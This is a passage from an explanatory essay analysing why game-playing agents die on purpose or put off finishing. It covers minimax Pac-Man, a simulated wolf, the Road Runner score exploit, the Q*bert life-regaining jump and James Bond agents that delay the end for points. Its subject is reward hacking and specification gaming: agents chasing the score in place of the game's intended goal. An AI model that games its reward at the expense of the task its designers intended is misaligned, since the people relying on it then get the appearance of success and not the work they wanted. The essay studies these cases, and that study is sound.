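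The program's values for a second small map, minimaxClassic, suggest the same preference. The assignment lists the value of the starting position as 9, 8 and 7 at depths 1, 2 and 3, which is one pellet minus the cost of the moves. At depth 4 the value is -492. With at most four moves, only one pellet, two moves and a death give that total (10 - 2 - 500). The search has found that the ghosts can force a loss by the fourth move, and the best result it can guarantee is to eat a pellet and be caught right after the second move. Surviving until the fourth move with the same pellet would score -494. The depth-3 search does not detect the forced loss, so it gives the program no such reason to die sooner.

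### The same score with different ghosts

By default, the ghosts in these exercises choose among their legal moves at random, whereas minimax assumes that they play optimally. The program can therefore often win from a position that it values as lost. On minimaxClassic, the depth-4 program calculated that it was certain to lose, but it won 665 of 1,000 games in the run that the James Madison University assignment reports. Stanford University, which has used the same exercise, reports a win rate of just under 50 per cent.

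Students then write an expectimax program, which searches in the same way but averages over the ghosts' possible moves instead of assuming the worst one. The reward, map and depth stay the same. On trappedClassic, this program tries to escape and wins about half of its games. Alpha-beta, a faster version of minimax that skips lines of play that can't affect the result and arrives at the same values, always loses there.

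According to Stanford's assignment, the expectimax program scores -502 when it loses on trappedClassic and 531 or 532 when it wins. The losing score is consistent with dying on the second move without eating a pellet. The higher winning score fits eating four pellets in eight moves (40 - 8 + 500). Compared with the quickest possible death, which scores -501, a failed escape scores one point less and a successful one scores 1,033 more. Trying to escape is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 1,034. At even odds, the expected score is 15.

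The penalties for playing on are too small to make the program rush the ghost when survival is merely doubtful. It rushes only when it calculates almost no chance of survival, which minimax does whenever the ghosts have any way to force a catch. Minimax does not account for how unlikely the ghosts are to find that way. Rushing would be correct by a single point if the ghosts played perfectly, but it needlessly loses half of the games against random ghosts.

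Removing the living penalty would not correct that belief. Every death without a pellet would then score -500, so the program's choice would depend on how it breaks ties, perhaps just on the order in which it considers the moves, and it might still walk into the ghost. Changing the model of the ghosts removes the behaviour without changing the scoring.

### The wolf and the boulder

In 2021, a simulated wolf became a popular joke on the Chinese internet. Its designers had built a game in which wolves were supposed to catch sheep, but after many rounds of training the wolf learned to run into a boulder and die. The best account in English is *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, uses the newsletter to present translations of Chinese writing on AI. The issue summarises an article from the technology outlet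 Xinzhiyuan, which draws on a video by one of the designers, who goes by Sdust.

The rewards were 10 for catching a sheep, -1 for hitting a boulder and -0.1 for each second without a catch. After an initial 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. A wolf that chased a sheep without catching it lost more points than one that ran into a boulder.

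How likely must a catch be before hunting pays? Let t be the number of seconds by which a hunt outlasts the run to the boulder, and p the probability that it ends in a catch. For simplicity, assume that successful and failed hunts take equally long and that a hunt yields at most one sheep. Compared with the boulder, hunting costs an extra 0.1t in time, saves the penalty of 1 and earns 10 with probability p. It is the better choice when

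10p - 0.1t > -1, or p > (t - 10)/100.

If an unsuccessful hunt lasts less than 10 seconds longer than the run to the boulder, the wolf should hunt even if it never catches anything. At 20 extra seconds, it needs a 10 per cent chance of a catch to make hunting the better choice, and at 30 seconds it needs 20 per cent. The newsletter gives neither the length of a round nor the wolf's success rate, so we can't tell which choice was better. But a moderately competent wolf would do better by hunting unless rounds were very long.

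At the start of training, a wolf moves more or less at random and rarely meets a sheep, so staying alive usually just means losing a tenth of a point every second. Boulders don't move, so the wolf can hit one without any skill. Training makes the actions that gave a higher return more likely, and for this wolf those were the ones that led to an early death. As it dies early more often, it has fewer long hunts in which to learn to catch sheep. Such a local optimum, like the pit in the strip game, would explain why the wolves got worse over time, but nobody appears to have published a measurement that tests this explanation.

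Some commenters blamed the reward design, but Sdust said the main problem was too few training iterations. Once the designers increased the number, performance improved, and the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. They apparently left the rewards alone, though this isn't explicit in the account. If so, Sdust's explanation is largely right, because hunting was already the better policy and the wolf had not yet found it. The commenters still had a point, because the time penalty made hitting the boulder early score better than wandering about and catching nothing. Without that penalty, wandering would have scored 0 and hitting the boulder -1. A heavier penalty for the boulder would also have made the early death less attractive.

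The wolf became famous because many people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, recognised their own working lives in it. One compared the lost seconds to youth and the sheep to promotions that never come, and linked the boulder to *tangping*, or "lying flat", a slang term for refusing to compete at work. In that reading, the wolf gave up because it realised that chasing sheep wasn't worthwhile. By the designers' account, it gave up before it had learned how worthwhile the chase was.

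### Telling the causes apart

The textbook grid can also produce a death like the wolf's, at the mild step reward of -0.04. Hahsler gives an agent a policy with a randomly chosen action for each square and cuts off each run after 100 moves. All 1,000 runs from the start scored exactly -4, which means that the agent never reached an exit and lost 0.04 on every move. Walking directly to the bad exit would have scored -1.12 if no move slipped. An agent that had to choose between those two policies should therefore take the bad exit, although the best policy on the same grid is worth 0.745. A step penalty of almost any size will make dying better than wandering without reaching an exit if the episode is long enough.

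Someone who sees an agent die early can therefore learn more by changing the conditions than by watching it again. If the agent still dies early after much longer training and with accurate knowledge of the game, dying early probably earns it the most reward, as it does in the gridworld when the reward per step is below -1.65. The minimax Pac-Man learns nothing between games, and more computing time would not help it, since a deeper search finds more ways for perfect ghosts to win. It needs a better estimate of how the ghosts move. According to its designers, the wolf needed only practice.

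## The Road Runner agent that dies to repeat level 1

Agents have learned to die on purpose in Road Runner, an Atari 2600 game based on the Warner Bros. cartoons. The game never takes points away, whereas the wolf lost points for every second it stayed alive. A death usually doesn't end the game, and one at the right moment sends the player back through part of level 1, where there are more points to collect.

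The player controls the Road Runner on a desert road while Wile E. Coyote chases him. Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner*, the documentation for the version that researchers use, lists everything that scores:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Road Runner eats a pile of birdseed | 100 |
| Road Runner eats steel shot | 100 |
| A mine, cannonball or rock hits the Coyote | 200 |
| A truck hits the Coyote | 1,000 |

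The player starts with three lives and loses one when the Coyote catches him, when he runs into a truck, a land mine or a falling rock, or when he falls off a cliff. Losing a life doesn't change the score, so an agent that receives the score as its reward gets 0 for dying.

The early levels are not hard for people. In *Submission #6392*, Lobsterzelda explains how to play the game in a tool-assisted run, which a player builds frame by frame on an emulator. On level 2, the player only has to keep running left and jump over the cliffs. The Coyote gets closer than on level 1 but can't catch a player who never stops. He doesn't get the roller skates that let him catch up until level 3. According to TASVideos, the site that hosts such runs, a player beats the game at the end of level 8, so an agent that keeps going back to level 1 leaves most of the game unplayed.

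### The Score Exploit

The fullest description of the behaviour comes from an experiment on a different question. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) examined whether an agent could learn a task without making a single disastrous mistake. An Atari agent can die millions of times in training without doing any harm, so the researchers had to choose which events to count as disastrous. In Road Runner, they chose losing a life on level 1. This looked easy to avoid, because the main way to die there is to touch the Coyote, and the agent can prevent that by running away.

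However, agents in this game tend to discover what the paper calls the Score Exploit. The agent kills itself at a precise moment, which makes it repeat part of level 1. It earns more points on level 1 than it would on level 2, which it needs a long time to master.

The agent learned with A3C, a method that trains on several copies of the game at once. Its reward was the game's points divided by 100, so a pile of birdseed was worth 1 and a truck hitting the Coyote was worth 10. Without supervision, it died on level 1 more than ten thousand times, about once every 200 frames. Some of those deaths must have been mistakes, since the count includes the early part of training, and the paper doesn't separate them from the deaths that led to more reward.

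### When a life is worth more on level 1

An example with invented numbers shows why dying can raise the agent's score. Suppose the stretch of road the agent repeats after a death holds 15 piles of birdseed, worth 1,500 points in total. From level 2 onwards, the road is an endless row of cliffs with 500 points of birdseed after each one. The agent clears a cliff with probability s. If it fails, it loses a life and tries the same cliff again. On average it clears s/(1 - s) cliffs per life, so each life it uses there earns an average of 500s/(1 - s) points.

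The agent is now near the end of level 1 with one spare life. It can carry on and use both lives on the cliffs, or it can die, repeat the stretch for 1,500 points and reach the cliffs with only its last life.

| Chance of clearing a cliff (s) | Points per life on the cliffs | Total if it dies and repeats level 1 | Total if it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,167 | 2,667 | 2,333 |
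| 0.75 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 9,000 |

The spare life is worth 1,500 points on level 1, regardless of the agent's skill. On the cliffs, its value depends on skill and exceeds 1,500 when s is above 0.75. More spare lives would raise both totals without changing this threshold.

An agent at s = 0.5 loses 1,000 points by carrying on. If a little practice raised s to 0.55, a life on the cliffs would earn 611 points, still far less than 1,500. So the agent has no reason to prefer level 2 until it is already fairly good at it, although at s = 0.9 it could earn 9,000 points instead of 2,000. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum for this reason, and add that a human player would never get stuck in it. They also note that the game gives agents an incentive to avoid dying on level 1, but that their agents never became good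 enough to learn this.

The exploit also slows the agent's improvement at level 2, which would end the exploit. The agent can get better at level 2 only by playing it, and if it uses up its spare lives on level 1, it arrives there with a single life. The wolf had a similar problem, because each early death cut short a hunt it could have learned from.

Discounting makes dying more attractive than it looks in the table. The agent gets the extra birdseed soon after its death, but losing the life doesn't reduce its score until the game ends one life earlier than it otherwise would. Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so if the game ended a thousand steps later, 1,500 points lost then would count for less than a tenth of a point now. The agent can therefore give almost no weight to losing any life except its last. Its choice depends mainly on whether it would score more in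 the next few hundred steps on level 1 or on level 2.

In the table, the cliffs never run out, but the real game has a last level. If play stops there, a spare life at the end is worth nothing. A perfect player who cared only about points should then use up the spare lives on level 1 before moving on, for 1,500 points each. Greater skill removes the benefit of the exploit only if later levels offer a better use for a life. A human player would presumably still not repeat level 1, because people also play to see the next level.

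### The popular version

According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the Road Runner agent dies so that it won't lose on level 2. The entry credits Saunders and colleagues and links to their blog post, but their paper says the agent dies because repeating level 1 earns more.

An agent that dies on level 2 loses one life and no points, just as it does on level 1, so level 2 has no extra penalty to avoid. In the invented example, the agent that repeats level 1 still goes on to the cliffs and loses its last life there, but it scores higher because it has collected an extra 1,500 points on the way.

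Removing the birdseed from the stretch that the agent repeats would also help tell the two explanations apart. If the agent died to avoid level 2, it should keep dying, but if it died for the points, it should stop, since repeating the stretch would earn nothing. The agent's weakness on level 2 does matter, as in the popular version, but only because it makes level 2 a poor source of points.

Stories like this one often change as people retell them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*, most told by the researchers involved. They observe that such accounts circulate mainly as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes and are seldom formally documented. The Road Runner case is documented in a paper, but the one-line version is easier to remember, perhaps because it gives the agent a familiar human motive.

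### Earlier signs of the exploit

Saunders and colleagues present the exploit as already known, citing *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). That paper proposes a way to encourage agents to visit unfamiliar situations, and its appendix sorts Atari games by how difficult they are to explore. In eight of the games, including Road Runner, Seaquest and Kung-Fu Master, agents find a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They find it with a very simple strategy, taking the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one. The paper doesn't describe the Road Runner exploit, and it doesn't mention dying or level 1.

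Hester, Vecerik and colleagues write in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) that agents typically reach super-human scores on Road Runner with an exploit that differs greatly from human play. Their own agent, DQfD, first imitated recordings of a person playing, then learned by trial and error with the recordings still in its training data. For Road Runner, they had five recorded games with scores between 8,400 and 20,200.

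An agent that only imitated these games averaged 8,795 points. DQfD averaged 50,200, and a comparable agent that never saw the recordings averaged 51,688. The recordings gave DQfD a lead for the first 36 million steps but no advantage after that. Hester and colleagues don't say outright that DQfD used the exploit. The similar scores make it plausible that it did, in which case five games of ordinary human play were not enough to prevent it.

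The exploit doesn't seem to depend on how many points each event is worth. Researchers often rescale the points before the agent receives them. Hester and colleagues used a logarithm, which made a truck hitting the Coyote worth only one and a half times as much as a pile of birdseed, while Saunders and colleagues kept the game's ratio of ten to one. Neither rescaling added a penalty for dying.

Of these three papers, only the one by Saunders and colleagues says that the agent exploits the game by dying. They don't report how many points the agent collected on each pass through level 1 or how many it would have earned on level 2. Their explanation is plausible and fits how the game works, but they didn't test it by changing the points on the road.

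Some results from Bellemare and colleagues are relevant to how much the exploit contributed to the scores. They trained agents both with and without a signal when they lost a life. If that signal ends the training episode, the agent has no reason to die for the points that follow.

| Agent | Average score without the life-loss signal | Average score with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 31,614 | 24,933 |
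| A3C | 36,934 | 41,059 |
| A3C with an exploration bonus | 49,030 | 50,646 |

If most of the points had come from deliberate deaths, the scores should have fallen sharply when agents were trained with the signal. Only DQN's score fell, by about a fifth. But the comparison doesn't isolate the signal's effect, because in the setting without it, the game also ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action. This makes both jumps and well-timed deaths harder. The agents trained with the signal may also have died on level 1 by accident and still picked up the extra birdseed. Even so, the results suggest that an agent can score 40,000 or 50,000 points on Road Runner without learning to value a death.

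### A penalty larger than any score

Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that lost points whenever it made a fatal move on level 1. They set the penalty 15,000 points higher than the best scores their unsupervised agents had reached, so no reward after a death could make up for it. Later agents have scored much higher, but repeating part of level 1 once could hardly have earned more than the penalty.

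The penalty applied only to level 1, which matters because the agent in the invented example eventually loses both lives whichever option it takes. An equal penalty for every death would lower both totals by the same amount and, without discounting, leave the choice unchanged. A penalty for deaths on level 1 lowers only the total for repeating that level. At s = 0.5, a penalty above 1,000 points would make carrying on the better choice.

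The agent with the penalty died on level 1 much less often than the unsupervised one, but it never stopped dying there, and its death rate did not appear to be falling towards zero. The exploit can't explain these deaths, because the penalty far outweighed what the agent could gain by repeating the level. Some deaths were unavoidable, since an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience a penalty, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid it. That would explain deaths early in training, but not those that continued long afterwards.

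At random times during training, the agent also got stuck in a policy of dying quickly, which earned it large negative rewards. Almost any other policy would have earned more, so the agent was failing to learn, not exploiting a loophole in the reward. Saunders and colleagues don't explain how this happened. The size of the penalty may have contributed, because a single death now outweighed everything else in the game. They warn, when discussing Space Invaders, that deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't always work well with such extreme rewards.

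They did investigate why mistakes persisted in Pong, a simple tennis game where moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen counted as the disaster. They suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on newer experience. An agent that has long avoided the bottom of the screen has no recent examples of the penalty, so its estimate of the danger can drift until it makes the mistake again.

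To test this, they counted how often a trained agent attempted the forbidden move, with and without further learning. They also tried removing the randomness from its choice of actions:

| Choice of actions | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

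Removing the randomness did not lower the rate while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning lowered it in both cases. The agent's probability of making the forbidden move also kept changing after it had mastered the game, ranging from one in a billion to as high as 0.3. This is good evidence of forgetting in Pong.

The paper's abstract attributes the penalty's general failure to forgetting, but the researchers did not repeat the test on Road Runner. Forgetting could well have contributed there too. However, a death in Road Runner can lead to more points, while the forbidden move in Pong brings no particular benefit. An agent that forgot the penalty in Road Runner might therefore rediscover the exploit rather than just make an occasional mistake. The periods in which the agent kept dying quickly need a separate explanation.

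An overseer program that had learned from a person when to block fatal moves did better, cutting deaths on level 1 from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

### Later scores

Scores on Road Runner have risen a lot since 2017. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares a new agent, MEME, with an older one, Agent57, after different amounts of training. The table also includes some earlier results.

| Player | Training | Road Runner score |
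|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator, best game | | 20,200 |
| A3C with an exploration bonus (2016) | 200 million frames | 49,030 |
| DQfD (2017) | up to 200 million steps | 50,200 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion frames | 25,303 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion frames | 168,665 |
| MEME (2022) | 200 million frames | 447,833 |
| MEME (2022) | 1 billion frames | 399,512 |

MEME's lower score after more training probably means little, because both of its scores have an uncertainty of more than 100,000 points. Other published scores for recent agents range from about 243,000 to 999,999.

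These results help to settle a disagreement between the early papers. Bellemare and colleagues describe score exploits as optimal by the standards of the Atari platform, whereas Saunders and colleagues call the one in Road Runner a local optimum. Saunders and colleagues were right that a much better policy existed, since an agent that scores 50,000 when more than 400,000 is possible has clearly not found the best one. They had in mind mastering the later levels, but the better policy could also have been a more profitable way to repeat an easy part.

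We can't tell from a score which of these is happening, but we can roughly estimate how fast the agent must earn points. Over thirty minutes, a common limit for Atari games, 447,833 points would mean about 250 points per second, or one truck hitting the Coyote every four seconds. An agent would need more than 1,100 points per second to reach that score in six minutes and 44 seconds, the length of Lobsterzelda's run. High-scoring agents therefore probably play for much longer than someone who runs straight through the game, and have a steady source of points. That source could be luring the Coyote under trucks, dying and repeating part of a level, or something else.

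The counter may also limit the very highest scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the score in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender resets to zero at one million. The emulator then gives the agent a reward of minus one million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can finish with nearly any score. The paper doesn't list Road Runner among these games, but 999,999 is the largest number six digits can show, so that score may reflect the counter's limit more than how well the agent plays.

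One can find out whether an agent uses the exploit by examining its games, especially where it dies and how many points it collects immediately afterwards. It would be strong evidence if the agent often died on level 1 even though it could easily survive there. One place to look is the Farama Foundation's *Road Runner*, a public dataset of expert play by an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

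## Deaths that cost nothing: Super Mario Bros., Bubble Bobble and Q*bert

A death in Road Runner uses up one of three lives, so the agent can repeat level 1 only a few times before the game ends. In some other games a death matters even less, because the program doesn't count lives or because the game soon restores the lost life.

Murphy's program, which paused Tetris, threw lives away in several of its other games. It looks at most 800 frames ahead, about thirteen seconds.

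### Mario and the first pit of World 1-3

Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing on one stretch of World 1-2 in Super Mario Bros. Mario kept jumping onto a ledge for its four coins and staying in the dead end there until time ran out. In one run he lost all his lives, restarted the game and reached the same place. After Murphy fixed a bug in the weighting of the objectives, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level on his first try. He then jumped straight into the first pit of World 1-3, which was easy to clear.

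Murphy believes the jump was the best future available to the program. Falling into the pit set Mario back only one screen, so starting again was worth almost as much as standing at the edge. The objective function didn't include lives, so there was no penalty for dying. Carrying on was probably worth little, because the level needs a lot of precise jumping and most of the 40 futures made little progress.

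The program may have left out the life counter because it uses only numbers that go up during the recording. The recording lasts little more than a minute, and the counter doesn't go up if the player gains no extra life in that time.

Including the number of lives could have made a difference. Murphy mentions a possible ordering that compares the world first, then the number of lives, then part of the score. Suppose Mario goes from three lives and a score byte of 40 to two lives and a score byte of 45. This ordering counts the change as a loss because it compares lives before points, whereas an ordering of world and score alone counts it as a gain.

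The length of the futures also matters, because the memory hardly changes until Mario reappears after a death. Suppose he needs 200 frames to reappear and another 150 to run back to the pit. A 100-frame future ends before the setback shows up in memory, while a 700-frame one gives him time to return and perhaps get past the pit. Only a future that ends soon after frame 200 shows the full setback. Even that future can't count against the jump, because the program scores a possible move only by the futures in which its objectives rise.

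Mario's supply of lives was limited all the same. Murphy reports some success on World 1-3, but Mario eventually killed himself too many times.

Murphy thought the level probably needed more futures. He also wanted the program to make better use of its ability to go back and replay a stretch of the game. When it does, it can calculate what fraction of the alternatives it tries would have been better. In his experience, a figure above 30 per cent tends to mean that Mario is stuck or close to death, and a figure below 5 per cent that things are going well. The program didn't use this figure. Murphy proposed that when Mario runs out of options, the program should go back repeatedly, further each time, until it finds a good future.

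A recording of a player dying in the game would also have helped, because it would show how far ahead the program has to look to detect the consequences of a death. Murphy was reluctant to use one because it would complicate what the program learns from a recording.

### Bub's spare lives

In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted Bub's lives at the start of the run. Murphy explains that dying "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner", and calls this a common theme in games where the player returns after a short delay. Because the delay is short, the program can look ahead past the death, where it finds only a healthy Bub in a different place. Bub also tended to hide in the bottom-left corner early in the run, so some deaths may have taken him where the program would have sent him anyway.

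The program left out the value of a spare life, which is that Bub can play on after a later mistake. That mistake is usually more than thirteen seconds away. With two lives left, a future includes the end of the game only if Bub dies twice in it.

When Bub is on his last life, a death ends the game instead of putting him back in the corner, and whatever progress he could have made is lost. This would explain why he suddenly became careful, although Murphy describes the change without explaining it. The program doesn't need a life counter for this because it simulates the death in advance. Its limited search has much the same effect as discounting in Road Runner, where losing any life but the last hardly mattered to the agent.

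The program treated health similarly in Hudson's Adventure Island. The hero, Master Higgins, bumped into rocks and became careful only when he had almost no health left. He also sometimes jumped into holes, and Murphy thought this was probably for the same reason as Mario. He completed several levels, then lost his last life by jumping into a skull surrounded by fireballs, so the program did not always avoid a visible danger even on its last life.

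### Pac-Man with nothing in reach

In the NES version of Pac-Man, the program had a simple objective, the score, and was very good at avoiding ghosts. Pac-Man chased them down corridors and turned straight towards them, because the program had already tested these moves on the emulator, where the ghosts changed direction in time. Once, Pac-Man slipped into a tiny gap between two ghosts, came out and did it again.

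Pac-Man died on the first level with 13 dots left. Murphy explains that he had wandered so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures the program simulated took him near one. With nothing to aim for, he ran into ghosts.

The short search explains this death better than a quantity missing from the objective does. The score already rewarded eating the remaining dots, but every future the search could reach earned about the same score, whether or not Pac-Man avoided the ghosts. Unlike the Berkeley Pac-Man, he lost no points for waiting, so he had no incentive to die quickly, but he had no incentive to stay alive either. A search long enough to reach a dot would have given him a reason to survive, since he had to be alive to eat it. Murphy thinks a good planner could probably solve the game with the score as its only objective.

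The program may also have used death to move Pac-Man, as it did in Bubble Bobble. After losing a life, he returns to his starting position, which could be closer to some of the dots. Murphy doesn't suggest this explanation, but one could test it by checking whether the futures that began with a death led to more points.

### The Q*bert player that earns its life back

Unlike these programs, an agent trained on the Atari version of Q*bert gained a life by dying, or at least got back the one it had lost. The player controls an orange creature that hops around a pyramid of cubes, chased by a purple, spring-shaped enemy. To complete a level, the player must change the colour of every cube.

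Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents for this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy. This method makes many randomly altered copies of a neural network, lets each copy play, and combines the changes that produced the highest scores into the next version. It uses only each copy's total score, so it needs no discount factor and no estimate of how much each move contributed.

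The network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and chose its moves based on the last few images on the screen. In each round, 798 altered copies played one episode each. The next version combined the best 50, giving the top copy about 8 per cent of the total weight and the fiftieth almost none. The researchers ran the training three times for each game, using 400 processors for ten hours each time. An episode could last up to 25,000 steps of four frames, or nearly 28 minutes of play. The researchers let episodes continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies that extend over several lives.

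One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until the enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, this earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent kept repeating the cycle.

If the enemy is worth P points, one cycle adds up as follows:

| Event | Change in lives | Change in score |
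|---|---|---|
| The agent jumps off | -1 | 0 |
| The enemy follows and dies | 0 | +P |
| The points bring an extra life | +1 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | +P |

The agent ends the cycle with the same number of lives and a higher score. It presumably needs at least one spare life to start, since a jump on the last life could end the game before the agent receives the points.

Suppose the game gives an extra life for every E points. A jump that earns P points then earns back P/E of a life, and an agent that starts with L lives can jump about L/(1 - P/E) times. An agent with three lives can make three jumps if they earn no points, about six if each earns back half a life, and about thirty if each earns back nine tenths. If P is as large as E, as the paper's description implies, the lives never run out and only the time limit stops the agent. If P is smaller, points collected between jumps would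 help make up the difference.

Unlike in Road Runner, the agent loses nothing by dying here, even if the program counts the lost life correctly, so an agent that looked further ahead would have no reason to avoid the jump itself. The only drawback is the time spent luring the enemy off the edge instead of completing levels, which matters if a skilled player could earn points faster in the usual way.

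It isn't clear how well the cycle scored compared with ordinary play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their basic evolution strategy with their own version of OpenAI's more specialised one. The table shows each method's three runs from best to worst, with scores averaged over 30 games per trained network. The early scores are from after two hours of training or a billion frames, whichever came first.

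| Run | Basic strategy, early | Basic strategy, end | OpenAI's strategy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The 263,242 score almost certainly comes from a different agent, which triggered a scoring bug worth close to a million points in some of its games. The paper doesn't say which run produced the jumping agent. If it came from one of the other two runs, it averaged at most 16,673 points, or about 600 per minute if it played for the full 28 minutes. In that case, either the cycle was slow or something ended it early. The jumping agent may also have come from another set of runs, because the researchers tried several settings for the number of copies they combined.

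Two choices in the training made the cycle easier to learn. First, Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not end the episode when the agent lost a life. If they had, the agent would have received no reward for anything that happened afterwards, probably including the points for the enemy, which dies after the agent has jumped. Second, they gave the agent the game's actual points. Many researchers instead clip each reward to between -1 and 1, so that killing an enemy is worth no more to the agent than changing the colour of a cube. Clipping would make the cycle less attractive than hopping around the pyramid, although the game would still award extra lives.

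The researchers noticed that agents trained with unclipped rewards pursued whatever gave the largest reward, sometimes neglecting the game's main aim. In Alien, for example, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where new enemies appear, to collect points for killing them. The agent couldn't tell when the invincibility ended.

An early death can also result from a failure to learn. In Seaquest, most of the agents dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until they ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute these quick, frequent deaths to the agents' inability to detect that the oxygen was low. This way of playing was a local optimum, easy to find and much better than random moves, but the agents gained nothing from dying. The Q*bert agent, by contrast, timed its jump to the enemy's position and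 earned points through its death.

### Fainting as a way out of a cave

A language model has also lost on purpose to get somewhere else, although nobody had set a reward for losing. In 2025, Anthropic streamed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game in which a player whose Pokémon have all fainted returns to a Pokémon Center, where they recover. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, which draws on an interview with the project's developer, David Hershey, confirms that Claude made all its Pokémon faint to escape from the cave Mt. Moon. Claude expected to arrive at the Center in the next town, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Google's Gemini AI panics and makes new agentic tools* (2025), but the game returns the player to the one used most recently. Mills, in *The blackout strategy*, reports at least eight deliberate defeats in a row,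 none of which helped. Claude's notes wrongly recorded the cave as cleared, so it treated each return to the Center as a success, looked for a road that didn't exist and wandered back into the cave, though it eventually got through. Hershey says in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) that the model was "not trained on Pokemon". It had a short prompt about the game and tools for pressing buttons, moving around and keeping notes. It therefore lost on purpose because of a false belief about where losing would take it, which its notes reinforced. Later Claude models lost progress in a similar way with Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. As *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* recounts, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, having thrown away the item that teaches Dig.

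## Agents that put off the end of the game

In the strip game with a living bonus, the agent stayed beside the door instead of going through it, because moving back and forth earned more than winning. Trained agents have done the same in real games. These agents avoid a win, or at least an ending that is due, whereas the program that paused Tetris was avoiding a loss.

### James Bond and the discount factor

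Of two agents that learned the Atari game James Bond, one clears the game with about 30,000 points, while the other delays the end and collects around 140,000. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) describe both in an appendix to *Agent57*, a paper about a more elaborate agent.

Both agents are versions of R2D2, an earlier Atari agent. The first uses a single discount factor, apparently 0.997. The second learns several policies with different discount factors and selects one at the start of each episode, favouring those with high recent undiscounted scores. In James Bond it selected policies with very high discount factors. Agent57 selects among discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 in the same way. In James Bond it started with low factors, moved to higher ones during training, and averaged 135,785 points.

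These agents act every four frames, or fifteen times a second, so a point one minute away is 900 steps away. It is worth 0.07 of an immediate point at a discount factor of 0.997, and 0.91 at 0.9999. Suppose that finishing the game at once earns 5,000 points, an invented figure, and that delaying earns 4 points per step until the thirty-minute limit, 27,000 steps away. The 4 points are roughly realistic, because the second agent's extra 110,000 points come to about 4 per step if it collected them evenly over thirty minutes.

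| Discount factor | Value of finishing now | Value of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 400 |
| 0.997 | 5,000 | 1,333 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 37,312 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 5,000 | 108,000 |

If finishing earned no reward, delaying would be better at every discount factor. The factor matters only when the agent has to sacrifice something to stay, such as by forgoing a bonus for finishing or going a minute without points before it can start collecting them. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues don't explain what the agent gave up in James Bond.

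Delaying is better play when judged by the score, which is the only thing the agents received from the game. Someone who wanted the agents to complete Bond's missions would call it an exploit. The researchers present it as an example of what an adaptive discount factor can achieve.

A high discount factor doesn't always favour delay. In Skiing, by their account, the reward comes only at the end and is a penalty in proportion to the time taken. An agent that discounts heavily can make such a penalty look smaller by postponing it:

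| Length of the run | Penalty at the end | Discounted at 0.997 | Discounted at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 40 | 6.6 | 37.7 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 0.0004 | 191.3 |

In Skiing, a slow run has a far better discounted return than a fast one at a discount factor of 0.997, but a worse one at 0.9999. R2D2 averaged -14,576 with its usual settings and -4,596 with a fixed factor of 0.9999, close to the human average of -4,337. NGU and MuZero scored -24,271 and -29,968, worse than random play at -17,098. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the game's difficulty to the long gap between an action and its consequences. The incentive to postpone the final penalty may also have contributed, though nobody seems to have tested this.

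### Exploring instead of finishing

A bonus that isn't part of the game can also give an agent a reason to stay. NGU (Never Give Up) learns a family of policies, most of which receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested it in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps.

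For a policy with a large enough bonus, the best plan is to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room. If each new square were worth 0.02, 200 of them would together be worth 1.73 at a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers point out that the conflict would disappear if the coin didn't end the episode, since the agent could then pick it up first and explore afterwards.

Avoiding the coin is a good strategy for a policy meant to explore. But NGU used one neural network for all its policies, and as the bonus grew, the policy that was supposed to collect the coin also began to fail. Using separate networks for the game's reward and the bonus made that policy much more reliable.

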